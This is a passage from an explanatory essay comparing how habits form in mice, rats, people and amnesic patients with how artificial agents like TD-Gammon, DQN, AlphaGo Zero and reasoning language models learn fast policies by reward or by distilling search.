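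Next the researchers recorded dopamine while mice learned. In the ventral striatum, it rose after water and dipped when expected water did not come, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, it barely responded to water but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, even when the mouse was wandering around an open box.

A signal that tracks turning might be only a signal for movement, and several results suggest that it was more than that:

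- It shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed or turning angle did not account for most of the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse made the same choice for the same sound as it had the last time.
- It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the mouse was making the same movement.
- It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

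Most of these comparisons used only six to ten mice. Task events explained a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the signal in the tail of the striatum, against 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum. The researchers think these figures are too low because they include long periods when the mouse was doing nothing in particular.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that produced the signal artificially. Light triggered a release of dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, just as the mouse was about to choose, on trials where the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over the session the mice came to favour the side opposite the release. This bias was no stronger on trials with the light than on trials without it, so the dopamine had strengthened the link between sound and turn rather than directly prompting the turn. Releasing dopamine when the mouse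 reached the side port had no such effect. The mice also did not seek out the place where they received the light, so they do not seem to have enjoyed it.

Natural releases had a similar effect. After a large one, the mouse was more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial, and its path to the port was more similar to the previous one.

Greenstreet and her colleagues then built a model with two learning systems, one trained by reward and the other by repetition. The repetition system alone kept choosing left and right equally often and never learned the task. The reward system could learn it alone. The two together learned faster, but only after the simulated mouse had begun to favour the correct answers, because until then there was nothing useful to repeat. Real mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, and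 had a consistent effect only once a mouse was choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

In this experiment, the tail stored choices that another system had made first, and in the model that system learned from reward by trial and error. The other system taught the tail in the sense that it supplied the right action, but the experiment gives no reason to think this teaching involved planning. When a mouse learns to go left by reward and then by repetition, the second cached policy is a copy of the first.

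It is less certain that the policy is a habit in the strict sense. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that "we have found a mechanism that we think is responsible for habits". But the researchers changed the size of the reward, not the mouse's desire for it. They could test for habit by letting a trained mouse drink its fill and then seeing whether it still ran to the correct side when the sound played.

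They also suggest that dopamine linked to movement may have this function throughout the striatum, but the evidence is mixed. They also found reward responses in the dorsolateral striatum just in front of the tail. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum came mostly after the outcome, dipped when reward did not arrive, and most resembled the prediction errors of a model that learns the value of actions. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models the signal in that region as the reward minus the reward that the stimulus predicted. Yin's rats needed the dorsolateral striatum to press the lever out of habit, so these results favour training by reward in the region that matters most for the lever experiments.

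### Working memory and a process that ignores errors

The second line of support for a value-free process comes from people doing a task that psychologists had long treated as the clearest case of learning by reward. Collins reanalysed experiments in which participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture on a screen. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. Feedback was truthful in six of the seven datasets, and the correct key for a picture never changed within a block.

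People learned almost at once with two pictures, as they would if they simply remembered the last result, but gradually with six. The usual interpretation was that six pictures exceeded the capacity of working memory and a slow reward learner took over. Collins tested this by looking only at mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys. Suppose someone has pressed one of them twice and the other once, and now makes another mistake. If negative feedback has lowered the value of the wrong keys, she should tend to press the one she has tried less.

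When there were few pictures, people avoided the mistake they had made more often. With six pictures, they did not reliably do so in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, people tended to repeat their mistakes late in learning. None of the models that combined working memory with reward learning could reproduce this, even when Collins let the reward learner ignore negative feedback altogether.

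Unexpectedly, in the model that fitted best, the slow process responds to "incorrect" exactly as it does to "correct", by strengthening the key just pressed for that picture. Miller and colleagues had proposed this rule. On its own the process performs at chance, but when working memory makes some of the choices, people press the right key more often than the wrong ones, and the slow process learns that preference. In simulations of a simple two-choice game, the resulting policy looked much like a reward learner's, which may be why researchers had mistaken one for the other. The model also fitted best in the seventh dataset, of 34 people, in which feedback was sometimes misleading.

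If Collins is right, short-term memory, rather than planning or reward, trains the slow process in healthy people. A defender of the stored-deliberation view can count each use of short-term memory as a small act of deliberation, so these results fit that view better than the rat results do.

She accepts that reward may still play some part, because a model combining working memory, repetition and reward learning also captured the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted less well. She also notes that when people are tested much later without feedback, and working memory can no longer help, their choices look like those of an ordinary reward learner. Fifteen showings of a picture within a few minutes is also very little training compared with Adams's 500 presses.

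Another set of experiments suggests that reward does train something in people directly. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* describes a game in which people chose cards for money by pressing keys. Their winnings depended on the card and not on the key, but they were more likely to press the same key again after a win than after a loss.

A planner who understood the game would have no reason to prefer the key, and a process that only copied actions would strengthen that preference equally after a win or a loss. The result must therefore come from a process that responds to reward and is not guided by the planner. The effect is a small bias from one trial to the next, not a habit. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* notes that researchers had looked for it mainly in locations and movements, where it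 may be hardest to suppress.

### More memory than a running average

The simple reward rule has another problem, which does not depend on habits. Eckstein and colleagues collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people playing a game with four keys whose payoffs drifted over 150 trials. They tested how well different models predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

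| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best incremental reward rule, with a term for repeating the last key | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with a neural network free to find any update rule | 60.8% |
| Same, but able to compare the chosen key with the others | 65.4% |
| Same, but with a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

The top two rows differ only slightly. When the researchers let a network learn its own rule in place of the standard one, it learned something very close to the standard rule, so that rule is about as good as one of its kind can be. But a learner that keeps one number per key discards nearly everything that happened, while people seem to track rewards over several timescales and use them to decide how much a new payoff should count.

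The model that matched the unrestricted network turned each payoff into a new value, depending on the state of its memory, instead of updating its old values step by step. This undermines the use of a fitted reward-learning rate as a measure of habit. It is weaker evidence about habits themselves, because habits form in stable conditions. In this game the best key kept changing, so participants had no chance to repeat one choice until they made it regardless of the payoff.

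### Trying to give people habits

All three accounts predict that enough practice will make people insensitive to devaluation, as it did Adams's rats. In the parallel account this happens because the stored values become reliable, in the caching account because a plan passes its threshold, and in the value-free account because the action has been repeated often enough. It has been surprisingly difficult to show this effect of practice in people in the laboratory.

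In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to show that extended practice can produce habits in people. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn snacks on an interval schedule, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and pressed the keys again without receiving any food. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. Activity in the rear of the three-day group's dorsolateral striatum had increased over training.

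In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments, some with existing tasks and some with new ones, in which they tried and failed to make people's behaviour more habitual through longer training. Four laboratories then preregistered a common method, and in 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported that the amount of training again had no detectable overall effect. An unplanned analysis suggested that people with little emotional stress did become habitual with practice, whereas people under more stress were habitual from the start. Because this effect appeared only after the researchers divided the participants, it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

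These failures do not favour one theory over another, because all three predicted success. A few days of key pressing may be too little for a person to form a habit, or people in a laboratory may pay too much attention to what they are doing for a habit to show. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found good evidence for the second explanation in 2019. They had people practise which key went with each symbol over several days, then changed some of the pairings. People pressed the new keys when they had time to think, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. They had formed the habit, but planning hid it when they had time to think.

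That experiment tested whether an old response survives a change of instructions, not the loss of its reward. Even so, it shows why a person can pass a devaluation test despite having a strong habit. It also suggests that planning hides habits better in people than in rats, which makes people without declarative memory more useful as evidence.

### What E.P.'s early mistakes imply

The scores of E.P., one of the two amnesic men who learned the object pairs, can be used to test the value-free rule. Bayley and colleagues did not make the following argument, which is inferred from those scores.

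In his first session E.P. picked the wrong object on 22 of 40 trials. Let H be the strength of the correct object in a pair, and suppose that he picks that object with probability H. When he does, the repetition rule raises H by α(1 − H). When he picks the wrong object, which happens with probability 1 − H, the rule lowers H by αH. The average change is

H × α(1 − H) − (1 − H) × αH = 0.

So repetition would not raise his score on average. If he starts at 45 per cent, the rule predicts an average of 45 per cent after 18 weeks. Within each pair, his choices would drift until he always picked the same object, right or wrong, and the chance of his settling on the right object in all eight pairs is 0.45⁸, or about 1 in 600. If he chose the stronger object more often than in proportion to its strength, his score would be more likely to fall than to rise. It would fall furthest if the experimenters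 had made his first choice in each pair the wrong one, as Hood and colleagues did with H.M., because he would then start out preferring the wrong object in every pair.

E.P. instead reached 85 per cent after seeing each pair 180 times, and later 95 per cent. Something sensitive to outcomes must have influenced his choices or the habit itself. It could have been slow learning from the feedback, as in the parallel account, or what he briefly remembered within each session, which his habit system then copied.

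A small contribution from short-term memory would be enough to train the habit. If it leads him to the correct choice on a small share f of the trials and has no effect on the rest, the average change in H is αf(1 − H), which is always positive. The table shows the predictions for α = 0.1, a rate chosen for illustration.

| Share of trials settled by memory | Score at the start | Score after 180 showings |
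|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 45% |
| 1 in 20 | 48% | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 92% |
| 1 in 5 | 56% | 99% |

E.P.'s progress falls between the second and third rows. If he had remembered the last result on one trial in 10 or 20, his first score would have been only 3 to 6 points higher, far too little to notice in a session of 40 trials. So his starting near chance does not rule out that short-term memory taught him everything he learned. His case refutes a pure repetition rule, but the combination that Collins found in healthy people would account for it.

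The monkeys are harder to explain this way. Malamut and colleagues showed each pair only once a day to animals that lost track of an object within two minutes, and the animals learned at the normal rate. They could not have chosen by remembering the previous day's result in short-term memory, so either food trained the stored choice directly or some overnight process contributed. Later experiments found that monkeys need the tail of the caudate for this task, and Greenstreet and colleagues regard that region as the counterpart of the tail of the striatum in mice. If the region receives only a signal for actions in monkeys, as it does in mice, some other part of the brain must have learned from the food first.

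Testing a person with amnesia as severe as E.P.'s on the same schedule would settle the question. The patient would see each of eight pairs once a day. E.P. saw each pair 180 times in 18 weeks, so the same amount of practice at this rate would take about 26 weeks. The patient would also learn a second set of eight pairs, each shown several times in a row on the same day, where short-term memory could help.

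If he learned only the second set, his habits would depend on a few seconds of memory to choose the right object, and repetition would then form the habit. If he learned both, feedback must have trained the habit across a gap too long for his memory.

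## 1992 to 2026: artificial agents trained by reward alone or by search

Engineers know what trained an artificial agent because they write its learning rule, whereas researchers have to infer from a patient's scores what trained his habit. Since the early 1990s, engineers have trained fast policies both by direct reinforcement and by distillation.

Their results bear on an objection that the animal evidence leaves open. Pressing a lever and picking a sponge are simple responses, so a defender of the stored-deliberation view could accept that reward trains them but deny that it could train anything skilful, because a reward shows only how well the learner did, not what it should have done instead.

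### Backgammon and Atari games

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, published a program called TD-Gammon that learned backgammon by playing against itself. He describes it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995). A neural network receives a position and estimates the chances of four outcomes: an ordinary win for either side, or a gammon for either side, which counts double. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. On each turn the program scores the position that every legal move would lead to and makes the move with the best score. It then corrects its earlier estimates:

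w ← w + α[Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed over all positions k up to t.

Here w stands for the weights and Y(t) for the estimate at move t. The term in square brackets is a prediction error, like the one in the rule for V. ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the estimate for position k. λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it 70 per cent and the one before that 49 per cent. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

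At first both sides played at random, and games that normally last 50 or 60 moves took hundreds or thousands. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games, and its input included hand-made descriptions of features that experts look for. In this case, learning from results worked about as well as learning from a teacher, even without those descriptions.

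TD-Gammon became much stronger when Tesauro added the same hand-made features to its input. Its first version lost 13 points in 51 games against three of the world's best players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who thought some of its strategies were better than those of top human players. From version 2.0 on, the program also searched a little further ahead, so only the results up to the first version come from the network and its simple choice rule alone.

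Even those earlier results involve some deliberation. TD-Gammon plans one move ahead, using the rules of backgammon to work out where each legal move leads and a trained evaluation to compare the resulting positions.

DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, chooses moves without looking ahead. Its network assigns a value to each joystick action from images of an Atari game, and the program usually takes the highest-valued action. It learns these values by the rule for Q that theorists use for model-free learning in the brain, with a network in place of a table and the game's score as the reward. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber stress that such a network has no slower system to suggest good moves during training. DQN does relearn from a random sample of its past moves, which resembles offline replay,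 but it does not work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Reward-trained systems have outperformed people at Atari games, so a skilled fast policy can form without a deliberative teacher if the learner gets enough reward.

### Copying a search

Anthony and colleagues trained a network by distillation instead, on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, it plays thousands of simulated games to the end, concentrates on the moves that have done best so far, and finally makes the move it has tried most. Their method, expert iteration, repeats four steps:

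1. The network plays against itself to produce a variety of positions.
2. The search analyses each position and records what share of its simulations went to each move.
3. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities for the moves match those shares.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches towards promising moves.

An example shows why a search is such an informative teacher. Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities in the table below, plays move A and eventually loses the game. REINFORCE, a standard way to learn from reward, makes the moves from lost games less likely and the moves from won games more likely. The table shows how each method changes the scores from which the network computes its probabilities, before multiplying by the learning rate. (It counts a loss as −1 and assumes that the network expected an even game.)

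| Move | Network's probability | Share of simulations | Change from REINFORCE | Change from copying the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 |

REINFORCE correctly lowers A, but it also raises C, which the search found to be the worst move. If the opponent had blundered later, REINFORCE would have raised A. These mistakes average out only over many games. The search provides a detailed target for every position, whoever wins.

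Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to copy a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move on a 9 by 9 board. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it had learned to play about as well as the deliberation it copied. When the network then guided the search, the guided search beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. Plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original plain search in only 56 per cent.

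A network can also become stronger by copying more of the deliberation than the final move. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, and another only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can avoid the most serious mistakes.

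Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, independently developed much the same method for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The network starts with random weights, and a search of 1,600 simulations chooses each move in its games against itself. Training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

In the first term, z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. In the second, π is the share of simulations that the search gave each move and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The result of the game therefore trains the network to judge positions, and the search trains it to choose moves.

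After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues also tested its network alone, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |
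| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did search. But it was 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search, so it would almost never win a game between them. Even after 29 million games of distillation, the fast policy still lacked much of what deliberation could do.

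DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming "its own teacher". At the start neither its network nor its search could play well, and everything they learned about good moves came from the rules and the results of games. The commuter works out her tram route first and follows it by habit later, but in AlphaGo Zero the search, which plans ahead, and the network, which suggests moves quickly, improved each other from the beginning.

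### Data and strength

The methods' data needs are hard to compare because search replaces real games with simulated ones. The Hex network trained on only 400,000 positions, but at 10,000 simulations each, the search played about 4 billion simulated games to label them. This trade is worthwhile when the rules are known and simulations take little compute, as in board games. A learner that does not know the rules would first have to learn them.

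Anthony and colleagues compared REINFORCE with expert iteration by using each to continue training the network that had already copied the plain search. Over five runs, with the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved more steadily. They think this is because the search considers several replies to each move, whereas a network that learns by beating its current opponent can become too specialised in beating that opponent. Because both networks started from a copy of a search, the experiment tested how well each method improves a good policy, not how well it builds one from nothing.

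Reward did better on a different kind of problem, the puzzle Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid and cannot pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by reward alone. After a billion steps, it solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen before. In an earlier project, a network that learned to imitate an expert solved 84 per cent of Sokoban levels. This suggests that reward may work better than imitation here, but the networks and the training also differed in other ways.

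On the hardest levels, a larger reward-trained network solved 80 per cent in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours. As in Go, searching at the moment of choice gave better results than a fast policy but took much more computing time.

*Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* describes a way to turn a planner for robot-control tasks into a faster, habitual system. The planner is slow because it generates a whole sequence of future states by gradually refining random noise. Two encoders are trained to produce similar outputs, one from the situation and the planner's action, the other from the situation alone. After training, the second encoder can be used without the first. A separate critic, trained on estimates of future reward, scores the candidate actions to choose between them. On a laptop,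 the habitual system made about 1,533 decisions a second in a set of maze tasks, compared with 2.8 for the planner, and scored slightly higher (164.5 against 163.6).

The researchers also tested direct distillation, which copies the planner's actions, and diffusion Q-learning, an existing method that learns a policy from estimated rewards and recorded behaviour without a planner. The table gives average scores for four groups of tasks, where 100 is roughly an expert's level.

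| Tasks | Habit from planner, with critic | Direct distillation | Diffusion Q-learning, no planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running and hopping | 89.2 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 82.3 | 67.0 | 60.3 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 80.3 | 61.0 | 80.5 |
| Ball in mazes | 164.5 | 159.9 | 159.8 |

Copying the planner clearly helped only in the kitchen tasks. Elsewhere the policy trained without a planner did about as well, and in the four-legged robot's mazes it did much better than direct distillation. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate copying from reward, because the critic brings reward into the habit policy and diffusion Q-learning also copies recorded actions. The results for the habit policy average five training runs, but those for the other existing methods do not, so small differences mean little.

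### A changed goal

These experiments did not change the goal after training, so the comparison must rest on how the programs work. DQN stores one value per action, which combines every source of reward. If some of the points became worthless, it would keep collecting them until new experience lowered its values, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it. AlphaGo Zero's network would likewise keep playing to win if the goal changed to losing. Adding its search would help only partly, because the search judges most positions by the network's old prediction of who will win. The plain search that Anthony and colleagues used would adapt at once, because it plays simulated games to the end and could count losses as wins.

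TD-Gammon would also adapt, at least partly, although it learned from results. Suppose that all losses are ordinary ones and that its estimates for two moves are as follows.

| Move | Ordinary win | Gammon | Loss | Value if a gammon counts double | Value if it counts as one win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The program would play B under the usual rules, but would switch to A as soon as someone told it that gammons no longer counted double. It could do so without further training because the network predicts outcomes and not only their combined value. (The predictions would still assume that both sides went on playing under the old rules.)

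A devaluation test would find goal-directed behaviour in TD-Gammon and a habit in AlphaGo Zero's network alone, even though that network was trained to copy a planner's moves. The test shows what a policy stores and whether it looks ahead, but not what trained it.

### Planning that reward produced

Reward can also train a network that deliberates. Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban with no model of the game and no search. It received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. But the network updates an internal memory several times before each move, which gives it room for some computation.

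When Guez and colleagues forced the trained network to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fast lookup should not benefit from extra time. The network also performed well on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that even a network with a single layer and one update per move refines its plan while it waits, although it plans less far ahead.

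Behaviour like this does not prove that the network plans, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined its internal activity in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The classifiers predicted much better from the network's internal activity than from the board alone. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate while the network waited.

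They then altered the plans, and this changed what the network did. In levels with a short and a long route, they changed the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for changes of the same size in random directions. Sending a box the long way worked in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for random changes.

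The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it switched from a blocked route to a longer one. The network's memory also has the same grid layout as the puzzle, which must make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

These results complicate the comparison with brains. The network became able to benefit from waiting within the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, at about the time its plans became readable. From then on it chose its moves partly by planning, and the reward reinforced the moves it had planned. A learner trained without a teacher can therefore still deliberate while it learns. Similarly, an animal that lost one planning system could in principle learn to plan with another part of its brain. The rats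 with prelimbic damage don't seem to have done so, at least not with the current value of the food.

### Written reasoning

Language models, which learn to predict text, can write out their reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2025 that reward can train this reasoning directly. Its model R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning for each problem and received a reward if the final answer was right and in the required format. Nobody gave it examples of reasoning to copy at this stage. Bush and colleagues point out that R1, a closely related model, corrects itself while it reasons, much as their Sokoban network revises its plans.

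R1-Zero did have a teacher, however, because its underlying model had first learned from an enormous amount of human-written text, including many worked solutions. Reward then made some kinds of reasoning more likely and others less likely, which is much easier than inventing reasoning from nothing.

Engineers can distil slow reasoning into a fast model. They have a model reason at length about many questions, keep only its answers, and train a model to give those answers immediately. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists three such projects from 2024. Distillation of this kind is the closest artificial counterpart of stored deliberation in people, since the slow process works out an answer in words and the fast one reproduces it. If reward trained the slow process, though, the fast answers also come indirectly from reward.

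Ziabari and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o produce 2,000 questions from examples written by cognitive scientists, each with a quick intuitive answer and a step-by-step answer of about the same length. The cognitive scientists checked these and revised about a fifth of the answers. Ziabari and colleagues then trained models to prefer one style or the other. With one training method, a version of Llama 3 scored 94.4 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems when trained to reason and 77.2 per cent when trained to answer intuitively. On a set of commonsense questions, the intuitive version scored higher, by 68.2 per cent to 60.9. With another training method, the arithmetic gap shrank to 7 points and the commonsense gap almost disappeared. The intuitive models learned from written examples and not from their own reasoning, so the study does not measure how well distillation works, but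 it suggests that distilling arithmetic into immediate answers would lose more accuracy than distilling common sense.

### What carries over to brains

Artificial agents can show that a learning mechanism is possible, but not how often brains use it. DQN shows that a skilled policy can be learned without a deliberative teacher, and the Hex network shows that a fast policy can store everything a simple planner can do. More examples of successful distillation would not make it more likely that the commuter's tram habit came from her planning.

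Artificial agents have also needed far more practice than animals or amnesic patients. TD-Gammon needed 200,000 games to become a strong intermediate player, while Adams's rats formed a habit within 500 rewards and E.P. learned his eight pairs in about 1,200 trials. But a network usually starts with random weights, whereas a rat has an evolved brain and has been learning other things all its life. The fact that machines learn slowly from reward is therefore poor evidence that animals must learn in some other way.

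Machines also learn things in a different order from people. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. *Learning to Play* (2026), about reinforcement learning in games, says that nobody knows how similar artificial and human thought processes are. It also links learning with fast, intuitive thinking and planning with slow, reasoned thinking. The Sokoban network does not fit this division because it learned to plan.

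Researchers who build distilled agents often present them as imitations of the mind. Anthony and colleagues write that repeated deep study gradually improves a person's intuitions, and *Habitizing Diffusion Planning* treats it as a known fact about the brain that goal-directed behaviour gradually turns into habit. The programs are not evidence for these claims, because they would work just as well if the claims were false.

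Artificial agents can still help researchers check their methods, because the source of the policy is known. AlphaGo Zero's network still plays strong Go after the search that taught it is switched off, but this does not show that it learned without the search. Switching off the search before training would have been much more informative, because the network would have had no search moves to copy. Likewise, damaging a rat's planning region is more informative when done before training, as Killcross and Coutureau did.
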